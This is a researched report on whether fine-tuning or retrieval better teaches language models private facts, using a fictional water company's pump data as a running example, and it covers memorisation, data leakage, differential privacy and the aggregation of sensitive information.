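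Models also have trouble combining facts that they learned separately. Suppose one Tarnwick document says that the pump at Eastmere station is a P-7, and another gives the P-7's failure pressure. A model needs both facts to work out the pressure at which the Eastmere pump will crack. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of question with facts about invented people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, which then recalled the individual facts very well. When asked where a person's spouse was born, the models usually succeeded if they could write out the steps, but all four did no better than chance if they had to answer without intermediate text.

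Increasing scale only slowly improves a model's ability to combine facts without written steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch began to combine two facts this way only in the largest runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens. Even then, 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

This does little to prevent disclosure. Many current models write out their reasoning by default, which is enough to answer the Eastmere question. Balesni and colleagues' models also succeeded without written steps when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of them came from pretraining. A model could therefore connect a private fact from fine-tuning with public knowledge it already had.

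### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Few organisations have enough documents that state each fact many times, in different words and in both directions, but another language model can write them. Yang and colleagues tried this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document. The model then writes a new text about how each pair or group of three relates, with the original document in its context so that it invents less. The number of combinations grows quickly, so twenty items from a Tarnwick report, such as the P-7, its casing and the 38 bar reading, would give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

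EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the original documents contained. After continued pretraining on them, Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39.5%. Training on the original documents was ineffective, and repeated paraphrasing soon stopped helping. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

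In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model generate several study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or explaining an idea by analogy. The model then wrote a new text for each strategy. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each method and a slightly newer version of the same Llama model. One test used obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about information in companies' financial filings.

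| Training data | Wikipedia questions | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right document in the context | 65.9% | 84.7% |

The model learned only a small part of what was in the documents through repetition. With Active Reading, it did almost as well on Wikipedia questions as the base model did with the page in its prompt. It fell well short of the same comparison on the filings, which are closer to what a company would want a model to learn. Learning more documents also made each fact harder to recall. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia pages, until they changed the training settings.

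Han, Kim and colleagues made the rewriting more efficient in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026). They found that four existing methods levelled off as the amount of data grew to 700 million tokens, while training on an equal mix of synthetic documents and synthetic questions kept improving results. The documents seem to supply most of the facts, while the questions presumably teach the model how to use what it has stored. Even questions about unrelated medical records helped a model recall facts from stories. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor results. Leaving the document's title or company name out of the text also lowered accuracy, which is the P-7 problem again.

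Han and colleagues then asked for documents that each focused on a particular question, which made the text more varied. They used this method to estimate how much synthetic text a model needs to match a retrieval system on questions about the stories. The estimate was 102 times the length of the original stories for a model with 14 billion weights, 142 times for one with 8 billion, and 813 times for one with 1.7 billion. If Tarnwick had 200,000 tokens of reports, the 8-billion-weight model would need about 28 million tokens of synthetic text. The estimates come from curves fitted to one set of stories, so a collection of repair logs could need much more or less.

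The cost is modest. For a writing model with M weights, a trained model with N weights and D synthetic tokens, Han and colleagues estimate the number of calculations as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

In the largest run, a model with 70 billion weights generated 700 million tokens of text, and a model with 8 billion weights was trained on them. This took 1.3 × 10²⁰ calculations, which one high-end processor could do in 18.5 hours at its theoretical top speed. Processors run slower in practice, but a small company or a determined individual could still do the work.

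Other recent work changes what gets rewritten. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method that first selects individual facts and then generates text around each one. This could help preserve a detail such as the P-7's failure pressure, which a general rewrite might leave out. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) applies rewriting to a much larger body of text, using a model with 7 billion weights to turn 10 billion tokens of Portuguese into about 30 billion in four styles. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that develops the EntiGraph approach, names proprietary document collections as one of its targets. Synthetic rewriting is therefore already a deliberate method for putting non-public data into weights. Any mistake the writing model makes goes into the weights too, possibly in hundreds of versions.

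### Forgetting and invented answers

Training on a narrow set of documents can damage a model's existing abilities. Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to help a model absorb more documents, but this damaged some of its existing abilities. Mixing in more general pretraining text restored them and, unexpectedly, also restored recall of the specialist facts. Han and colleagues included 10% general text to preserve existing abilities. Fine-tuning can also erode a model's refusals, and Heimann and Jacob found that the extent of this depended on how they weighted the loss.

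New facts can also make a model give wrong answers about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether a Google model already knew the answers, judged over many attempts. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

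accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts that the model had fitted so far, as a share of the whole training set, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the model had firmly known dropped from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. This is a concern for Tarnwick, whose purpose is to teach the model something it doesn't know.

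Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in open-weight models and found a likely cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. Training on a million new places cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, and by at most 4 when they were codes. The codes should have done similar damage if the model had run out of capacity or learned a general habit of guessing.

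Their explanation is that similar names have similar internal vectors. Learning a new fact shifts the answers for old subjects in proportion to the overlap between the vectors, so training on a fact about Bergadena also pushes the answer for Milan towards the wrong country. By the same logic, training a model on the P-7 could introduce errors into its answers about the P-8. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more probable in irrelevant contexts, so the model might start to give 38 bar for other pumps.

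Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier snapshot. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. An organisation might try this to teach a model its house style without its secrets, although a model's failure to answer a question is weaker protection than leaving the document out of training. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the size of these effects in the largest systems is uncertain.

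Becker and colleagues did the opposite and removed unfamiliar claims from the training answers. They kept only the claims that the base model recalled consistently when questioned in several ways. When the fine-tuned model wrote short biographies, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 36% to 56%. But it declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of correct claims roughly halved, so much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The same filter would delete "38 bar" from Tarnwick's training answers. It therefore suits teaching a model how to respond, while new facts would have to come from continued pretraining or retrieval.

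Some of the forgetting may be reversible. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that new facts can interfere with a model's recall of old ones without erasing them.

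## What retrieval adds and what fine-tuning adds

People who build these systems often follow the rule that retrieval supplies facts and fine-tuning supplies skills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that a model with only fine-tuning learns style and format but may invent facts, while a model with only retrieval has the facts but may not use them well. On this view, Tarnwick should keep "38 bar" in a searchable report and use training only to teach the model how its engineers diagnose faults.

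The rule depends on three premises:

1. A model uses a fact more reliably from its context than from its weights.
2. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers but adds few facts.
3. Documents in the context cannot give a model a skill.

Only the premise about context has fairly solid support from controlled comparisons, and even that depends on how somebody prepares the training text.

### The same facts by both routes

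The cleanest test gives a model the same text either in its context or through training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and several invented datasets, including the fictitious celebrities from the reversal curse experiments. With the whole celebrity dataset in its context, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, because it always preferred names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence.

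The advantage was smaller on a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, in which nonsense words replaced the real ones. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals there, perhaps because other facts in the training text supported the same answer. When the text gave only one fact about a category and the questions asked what followed from it, putting the text in the context helped very little.

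Lampinen and colleagues skipped the search step, which a real retrieval system needs. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) included it, using 117 news articles too recent for Llama 2 to have seen and four questions about each. Fetching the single best-matching article worked almost as well as giving the model the correct one, but fetching five chunks was clearly worse. Continued pretraining on the original articles helped only modestly. Training on up to 40 rounds of varied rewrites came close to whole-article retrieval, though part of that success may come from overlap, since GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rewrites. Without rewrites in question form, training only came close to five-chunk retrieval.

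Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training data, then fine-tuning on the result. In many cases this worked better than putting the original text in the context. A model can draw an inference from a document in its context when the question arrives, whereas a fine-tuned model does much better if its training data already includes that inference.

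The strongest evidence that training can add facts comes from Han and colleagues, who compared training on their mix of synthetic documents and questions with using a good retrieval system. The table shows the percentage of questions that two models with 8 billion weights answered correctly.

| Questions and model | Untrained model with RAG | Trained model, no documents | Trained model with RAG |
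|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Stories, Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical records, Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical records, Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial filings, Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial filings, Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat RAG in five of the six cases, though by only about 1.5 points on average across all six. The trained models had practised answering questions about similar documents and the untrained ones had not, so some of their lead may come from better question-answering skill. But a model that answers most questions about a set of stories without access to them when answering has clearly learned facts from training. The claim that fine-tuning adds few facts holds for short training on unmodified text, but not for training on enough rewritten versions of it.

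### Questions about the events of 2024

A comparison from January 2026 seems to favour fine-tuning even more. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's accounts of 2024 events. They tested three models whose training data ended before then. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

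| Model | Alone | With RAG | After continued pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with instruction training | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

The low scores after continued pretraining are expected given the experiments on repeated text, since the models trained for 20 passes on the articles in their original wording. The last column is harder to interpret. The researchers cut the articles into 200-token passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. Many test questions were therefore similar to a training question about the same passage, and sometimes presumably about the same fact.

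That is a legitimate way to teach facts, but the model could also have learned what a correct option tends to look like when a language model writes the test. Test-taking tricks can raise scores a lot. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest option scores well above chance.

The scoring differed too. For supervised fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues added an output layer and trained it to choose among the options. For the other methods, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D. Two of the three models had no instruction training and may have handled that format badly. The two versions of Llama 2 give some indication of how much this matters. Instruction training raised the score by about 5 points without documents and 8 points with them, even though it added no knowledge of 2024.

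On an older set of science questions, supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's score from about 35% to about 80%. Continued pretraining on 17 million science sentences added at most 2.1 points in any subject for any of the three models. The model may have stored those sentences but been unable to recall them, or the supervised training may have mostly taught it how to take the test. To distinguish between these explanations for the 2024 events, one could train a model on questions about half of the events and test it on the other half. Any improvement would have to come from something other than knowledge of the tested events.

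So the 81.3% probably reflects a mixture of knowledge and format, in unknown proportions. The 65.4% is easier to interpret because RAG did not change the weights, although its prompt included three worked examples that may also have helped with format. The questions also suited retrieval, because each question came from one short passage. They were supposed to require several facts, but a single successful search could supply them all.

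### When retrieval does not help

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for retrieval. Buskila compared Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion weights, with MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemma scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with RAG. MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with RAG. The difference between the two models was statistically significant, but neither change from RAG was.

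The retrieved passages did change answers. For Gemma, RAG corrected 156 wrong answers and made 145 right ones wrong. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong.

The choice of corpus probably explains much of this. In the test on 2024 events, the corpus contained every answer, and the models had never seen the material. Buskila's corpus consisted of explanations from a different medical exam, chosen to avoid leaking answers, so it may often have lacked the information a question required. The search query also included all four answer options, so it could retrieve passages about the wrong ones.

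The questions also matter because a typical one describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The model has to weigh several findings together, and a relevant page may not be enough to answer the question. Buskila adds that a model this small may struggle to use three extra passages, and that MedGemma had probably learned much of the material already.

If diagnosis is a skill, the result fits the rule that fine-tuning supplies skills. But the experiment cannot show whether MedGemma reasons better or knows more medicine. It also compares a professionally adapted model with retrieval from one fairly modest corpus. Someone choosing a small medical model could reasonably use the result, but it doesn't show that retrieval is weaker than fine-tuning for medicine in general.

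### Trading training data against a retrieval store

Retrieval can help even when a model has already seen the information. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models searchable stores of different sizes, drawn from the same web collection, and measured the loss on the correct answers to nine sets of questions. They fitted the results with

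L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. P is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the improvement from retrieval. The remaining constants vary by question set. In seven of the nine sets, δ and ζ are positive, so the improvement shrinks as models get larger or train for longer. For Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so tripling a model's size while keeping the same number of training tokens per weight cuts the improvement roughly in half.

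Accuracy on multiple-choice questions showed the reverse pattern, with larger and better-trained models gaining more from retrieval. A passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable option, and in larger models the increase more often led to a correct choice. Whether retrieval matters less as models grow therefore depends on the measure, and accuracy is the relevant one for someone who wants a correct answer.

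Singh and colleagues also compared stores of unseen text with stores of text from the model's own training data. For models with 728 million weights or more, the familiar text gave 72–92% of the improvement that unseen text gave. Retrieval seems to have worked mainly by making information from training easier to use. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models hold nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested but fail to recall many of them. It fits less well with Buskila's suggestion that MedGemma had little to gain from material it already knew, although Singh and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, while Buskila counted correct choices.

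A small store, with one token per weight, gave models a median of 91% of the largest improvement observed. Beyond roughly five training tokens per weight, each stored token could also replace several training tokens. Commercial models train well past that ratio, but they have far more than 3 billion weights, and replacing training tokens with stored ones helps little if more training would barely improve the model. The estimate also counts only tokens and leaves out the resources needed to store and search them.

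### Teaching a skill through documents

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How To Train Your World Model*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval for predicting the result of an action, a task closer to a skill than to a fact. An agent proposes five actions, a second model predicts the result of each, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result. The researchers either fine-tuned the predictor on recorded steps or had it retrieve five similar steps as examples. They tested four models in five text-based settings, including household tasks, an online shop and a word game that involves deception.

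Fine-tuning led to higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. Retrieval led to higher rewards in the word game with all four models. It also needed far less data. In two settings, retrieval was near its best with only 40 recorded steps, while fine-tuning got almost no reward with the same amount. Fine-tuning began to work at around 80 steps and kept improving with more. In 9 of the 20 combinations, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simpler approach, such as plain prompting or using no predictor.

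Other experiments show that models can pick up a procedure from examples in the context. Lampinen and colleagues invented a set of rules for transforming expressions, loosely based on calculus. In preliminary tests, models applied the rules to new combinations better when given examples in the context than after fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with exact grammars. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings of the kind the model had trained on, but the two did equally well on strings of a different kind.

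The premise that documents cannot supply a skill is therefore too strong. If Tarnwick had records of forty fault diagnoses, it would probably do best to retrieve those most similar to the current fault as examples. If it had several thousand, training on them would be more attractive, particularly if new faults resembled the old ones.

### Systems that use both

Retrieval and fine-tuning can be combined, as OpenAI did when it let fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss browse the web. In Han and colleagues' results, adding RAG to the trained model gave the best score in all six cases.

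A developer can also train a model to use retrieved text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one way to do this, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT). Each training example contains a question, the right document and several distractors. The target output quotes the right document in its reasoning and then gives the answer. Tarnwick could put the P-7's failure report next to a page about the P-8 and train the model to quote the report. This is meant to teach careful reading, but it would also put "38 bar" in the training data, and the weights might retain it.

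Ashok and colleagues trained their predictor in a similar way, on prompts that included retrieved steps. They excluded steps from the same episode from the search because those steps could have revealed the answer. This hybrid did best in 17 of the 20 combinations. On average, agents that used it earned 77% of the reward they would have earned with perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

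Fine-tuning can also improve the search, as it did for Lawton and colleagues' embedding models. This training changes which facts reach the answering model but teaches it no new ones, so in a simple comparison the improvement would appear to come from retrieval instead of fine-tuning. *RING* (2026) does without an external search. It puts the new knowledge inside the model and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to retrieve it, with a separate component to protect existing abilities.

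Retrieved documents can also be supplied to a model as changes to its weights instead of as text. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the two methods and their combination. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the average score was 22.0 without documents, 25.6 with changed weights, 28.0 with text and 30.6 with both.

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest system to classify, which is designed for private scientific knowledge. The researchers trained a small expert model, with 1.7 billion weights, on several hundred papers in one field and then on questions and answers. For each question, the expert generates background text, but the main model never receives it. Instead, software compresses the expert's internal activity into four vectors, converts them to a form the main model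 can process, and inserts them into that model's input. The main model's 8 billion weights do not change.

The knowledge enters through the context, as in RAG, and varies with the question, but it comes from weights trained on the documents, as in fine-tuning. If Tarnwick built such a system and then deleted a report, the expert could still supply what it had learned from that report. Deleting the expert would remove that knowledge and leave the main model unchanged.

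An AI judge scored answers in two fields, catalytic materials and vaccine additives. The last column gives accuracy on general questions, on which the researchers did not test RAG.

| System | Materials (out of 10) | Vaccine additives (out of 10) | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 6.08 | 5.61 | 42.2% |
| With RAG | 6.75 | 6.04 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 7.92 | 6.72 | 37.7% |
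| With the expert's vectors | 8.40 | 7.19 | 42.4% |

The comparison with RAG has the same weakness as the one on 2024 events, because the expert was trained on questions from the same collections as the test. On another measure for the materials questions, which compares an answer's wording with the reference, the full system scored 69.1 and RAG 61.1. The system's score fell to 66.3 without the training on papers and to 65.2 without the training on questions and answers. Learning the form of the questions therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as learning from the papers.

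Li and colleagues also built a router that sends general questions straight to the main model, and it chose the right route more than 99% of the time. RAG systems could use a router too. In tests by Abonizio and colleagues, adding retrieved news articles to unrelated general questions reduced accuracy more than all but one of their training methods did.

### Which method suits which knowledge

Retrieval is better for exact, private or changing facts, because the model can copy a figure from the page and the owner can replace the page when the figure changes. In one example from Li and colleagues, the system with vectors described a preparation method broadly correctly but confused nanometres with micrometres in the mean size, a thousandfold difference. RAG could copy the value from the retrieved passage. An engineer who asks about the P-7 also needs that precision.

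Training helps more when the useful knowledge is spread across a whole field, or when a task recurs often enough to provide many examples. In these cases, it works best with varied text and practice questions, and adding retrieval usually improves the result further. When only a few examples of a task are available, putting them in the context makes more sense than training on them.

This is less certain for current frontier models, because none of these comparisons involved fine-tuning one. Most used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The largest model of known size tested with both methods had 31 billion weights, and the differences were already smaller in that test, which was part of the study by Ashok and colleagues. In the online shop, an agent based on an 8-billion-weight Llama earned 49% of the reward available with perfect predictions after fine-tuning, and 24% with retrieval.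 An agent based on the 31-billion-weight Gemma earned 94% after fine-tuning, 92% with retrieval and 90% with no predictor.

The advice on private facts should also apply to larger models, since they still lack any figure that was not in their training data. The case for fine-tuning on a frequent task is weaker, because a frontier model may already do the task well or learn it from a few examples. For broad, mostly public knowledge, it is unknown whether retrieval or fine-tuning works better at that scale. The leading models already hold most such facts, so the remaining problem is largely recall, which both a retrieved page and training on questions can help with.

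## Non-public data and how it can come back out

Non-public data is data that outsiders cannot lawfully or easily obtain, such as Tarnwick's failure pressure for the P-7. Retrieval and fine-tuning add the most to a model when they supply such data, but that is also when the owner has the most to lose if the model discloses it to the wrong person.

### What public text leaves out

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would harm national security. A model trained on public text may still be able to outline a classified subject. For example, it might identify a navy's submarine and give outside analysts' estimates of its range, but not the range the navy measured. When public estimates disagree, a single number from a classified page can settle which is right.

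Proprietary data belongs to a company that keeps it private for commercial reasons. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the examples of a law firm's case documents, a drug company's internal research reports and an investment bank's risk models. A model trained on public text can usually explain how a product should work, because patents and data sheets describe this, but it lacks the costs, tolerances and failure records that a company builds up over years of use, such as Tarnwick's 38 bar.

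Some scientific data is open only to researchers who apply for it and accept conditions on its use. Genetic sequences linked to patients' medical records are a common example. Papers based on such data report averages and conclusions, which a model may have learned. Without the individual records, though, the model cannot help anyone test a different hypothesis or find a pattern the original researchers did not look for.

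Laboratories and workshops also have a lot of know-how that they never publish. Journals mostly print experiments that worked, so a model trained on them may recommend a method that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned. Some know-how exists only in people's heads. A Tarnwick fitter may know that a P-7 hums shortly before its casing cracks but never have put this in a report. Neither retrieval nor fine-tuning can give a model this observation until somebody writes it down. A fitter may do so by accident when asking a chatbot why the pump is humming, so chat logs may come to contain know-how that is not in any manual.

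All these categories describe who may see the data, not how dangerous it is. Much classified paperwork is routine, and some hazardous information is available in any university library.

### In a document store or in the weights

Documents in a retrieval store stay separate, so each can have its own list of permitted readers. German describes secure systems in which an analyst who works on Iraq can search only a library of documents about Iraq. The commercial language model that writes the answers was not trained on the classified files. If the analyst asks about secret reports on China, no text from those reports reaches the model's context, so it has nothing secret to disclose even if it doesn't refuse the request.

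Fine-tuning on Tarnwick's failure report changes a great many weights slightly, and training on the other reports changes many of the same ones. No part of the model corresponds to the failure report alone, so nobody can restrict the report to the engineers or delete it cleanly. The surest way to remove it is to go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without it. Until then, anyone with access to the model can ask about any document used in the fine-tuning. Refusal training could teach the model to decline some of these questions, but the information would remain in the weights.

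An owner could instead train a separate model for each group of readers, which is practical for two or three groups. But if an agency divides its secrets into ten compartments and staff can have access to any combination, there are 1,023 combinations, and each would need its own model or some way of merging several.

Leaks from the weights are also harder to investigate. The model may reproduce part of a document and invent the rest, and there is no equivalent of a retrieval log to show which documents were involved.

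A document store can still leak if somebody sets a permission wrongly. German notes that a commercial service may also keep uploaded text in a temporary cache or use it to train later models. Such training puts text that the owner supplied only as context into the weights. Secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session for this reason.

Researchers have extracted text from both kinds of system. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that every commercial model tested produced thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. Other teams have obtained private passages from retrieval stores.

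### How much a model can memorise

A model that outputs a sentence from its training data has not necessarily memorised it. It might write that a pump's casing is made of cast iron simply because many casings are. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorisation from general knowledge by measuring how well a model compresses a text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode. If p₀ is the probability that a reference model with broad general knowledge gives to the text, and p is the probability from the model under test, then

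memorised bits = log₂(max(p, p₀) / p₀)

Suppose the reference model gives "38" a probability of 1/64 as the P-7's failure pressure, and a model fine-tuned on Tarnwick's reports gives it 1/2. The ratio is 32, so the fine-tuned model has memorised 5 bits. If both models gave the cast iron sentence the same probability, the fine-tuned model would have memorised zero bits of it.

To find the upper limit on memorisation, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The estimate of 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models* is for factual knowledge, so the two figures do not conflict. If the higher figure holds for larger models, 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text was around 7 terabytes, nearly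 two thousand times as much. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual items until they reached their capacity, then relied more on general patterns. A model is therefore fairly unlikely to reproduce an ordinary web page from a huge training set exactly.

A fine-tuning corpus is rarely large enough to offer that protection. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per trainable number in the small correction that LoRA adds to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, a correction with 10 million numbers could store 20 million bits. Tarnwick's 200,000 tokens of reports, at about four characters each, come to 6.4 million bits before compression. Even the correction from a cheap fine-tuning run could store them all, so how much the model memorises depends on the training.

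### What makes memorisation likelier

How often a piece of data is repeated in fine-tuning greatly affects whether the model will reproduce it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four open-weight models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Some appeared once and others up to 50 times. They then counted how many the trained models reproduced for someone who already knew the surrounding text.

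In the best-controlled version of the test, the same 50 values were planted in Gemma 2's training data at each level of repetition. The model reproduced none of them when the data contained one copy of each, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty. Training went through the data three times, so ten copies meant thirty exposures.

The other models needed different amounts of repetition. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 reproduced 64% of the values that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 reproduced almost none of those but 62% of the values that appeared fifty times. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a number of copies that is safe for one model is safe for another.

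Going by these results, a small model trained briefly might not disclose a detail that appears only once in Tarnwick's reports, but it would also learn that detail poorly. Developers who want a model to know a small corpus therefore generate hundreds of rewrites. This repetition lets anyone who can query the model, not just an engineer, get "38 bar" from it.

Rewriting also makes leaks harder to detect by searching the output for exact wording. For a trade secret, the fact usually matters more than the wording, and a model trained on rewrites might answer "38 bar" whenever somebody asks, yet pass the test because it never quotes the failure report.

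Training on the same data repeatedly has a similar effect to including extra copies of it. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model could predict its training examples almost perfectly after 16 passes, whether there were 200 examples or 3,200. Adding documents to a small corpus did not reduce how much the model memorised about each one.

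Larger models also memorise more. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorisation rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds a similar amount. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a text. Noor and colleagues' copy counts may therefore understate the risk for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. Other factors also matter, since Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 behaved very differently despite having about the same number of weights.

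LoRA alone is not a dependable safeguard, although the evidence on it looks contradictory. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models copied almost no training text after LoRA fine-tuning, and much less than after full fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, but two of their models reproduced most of the values that appeared ten times. Their models had also been trained to pick out names, phone numbers and other personal details from text, which may have made them more likely to output such values. A short phone number may also be easier to store than a long passage.

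There is also no reliable way to predict which secrets will leak. Noor and colleagues tested three statistical scores that auditors use to detect signs of memorisation. With the best two scores, a value the model reproduced had a 69% chance of ranking above one it did not. With the third, the chance was 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Auditors therefore have to test whether the model gives out the information, and a clean result covers only the questions they tried.

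### Training that limits memorisation

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the trained model. The usual method caps each example's influence on the weights and then adds random noise. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible trained models, it guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

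A small ε means the model would have turned out much the same without the example. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5, which allows the probability to change by a factor of up to 148, and a δ of 0.00001. None of the planted values came out in 9,600 tests across the four models, even though this guarantee seems weak. Capping each example's influence without adding noise was much less reliable. With the cap alone, Llama 3.2 reproduced every value that appeared fifty times.

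The formal guarantee covers one copy of one example. For fifty copies, the exponent grows from 5 to 250, and the limit becomes too loose to be meaningful. The absence of leaks at fifty copies is therefore an experimental result for these models and tests, not a mathematical guarantee.

Differential privacy substantially reduced the models' ability. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%, Llama 3.2 fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2 from 87% to 74%. Tarnwick also faces a more basic difficulty, because a method that keeps any single report from affecting the model much will also keep the model from learning what only that report contains. Differential privacy is therefore suitable for teaching a model an organisation's vocabulary and style, but makes little sense for teaching it the organisation's secrets.

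One of the four models, VaultGemma, was pretrained with differential privacy. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still reproduced 46% of the values that appeared fifty times, because the earlier protection covered only the pretraining data and not the data added in fine-tuning.

### Harmless pieces that add up

Private information can also come out when no single document reveals it. Suppose Tarnwick secretly plans to buy a neighbouring water company. Its ordinary files include a room booking by the legal department, a request for the neighbour's pension accounts and a travel claim for a trip to the neighbour's home town. None of these is confidential, but someone who reads all three could guess the plan.

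Governments knew about the problem of aggregation long before language models existed. Executive Order 13526, which set US classification rules in 2009, let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed something that the individual items did not.

A retrieval agent can trace related pieces of information across files within seconds, whereas a person usually needs time and luck to find them. Every file may pass its permission check because the sensitive fact appears only when the pieces are combined, so an administrator has no single file to restrict.

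Software might also help catch such combinations. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage its classification processes, as Lawrence and Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. A system that compares many documents could detect a revealing combination that a person reviewing one document at a time would miss, but the system itself would need access to all the pieces.

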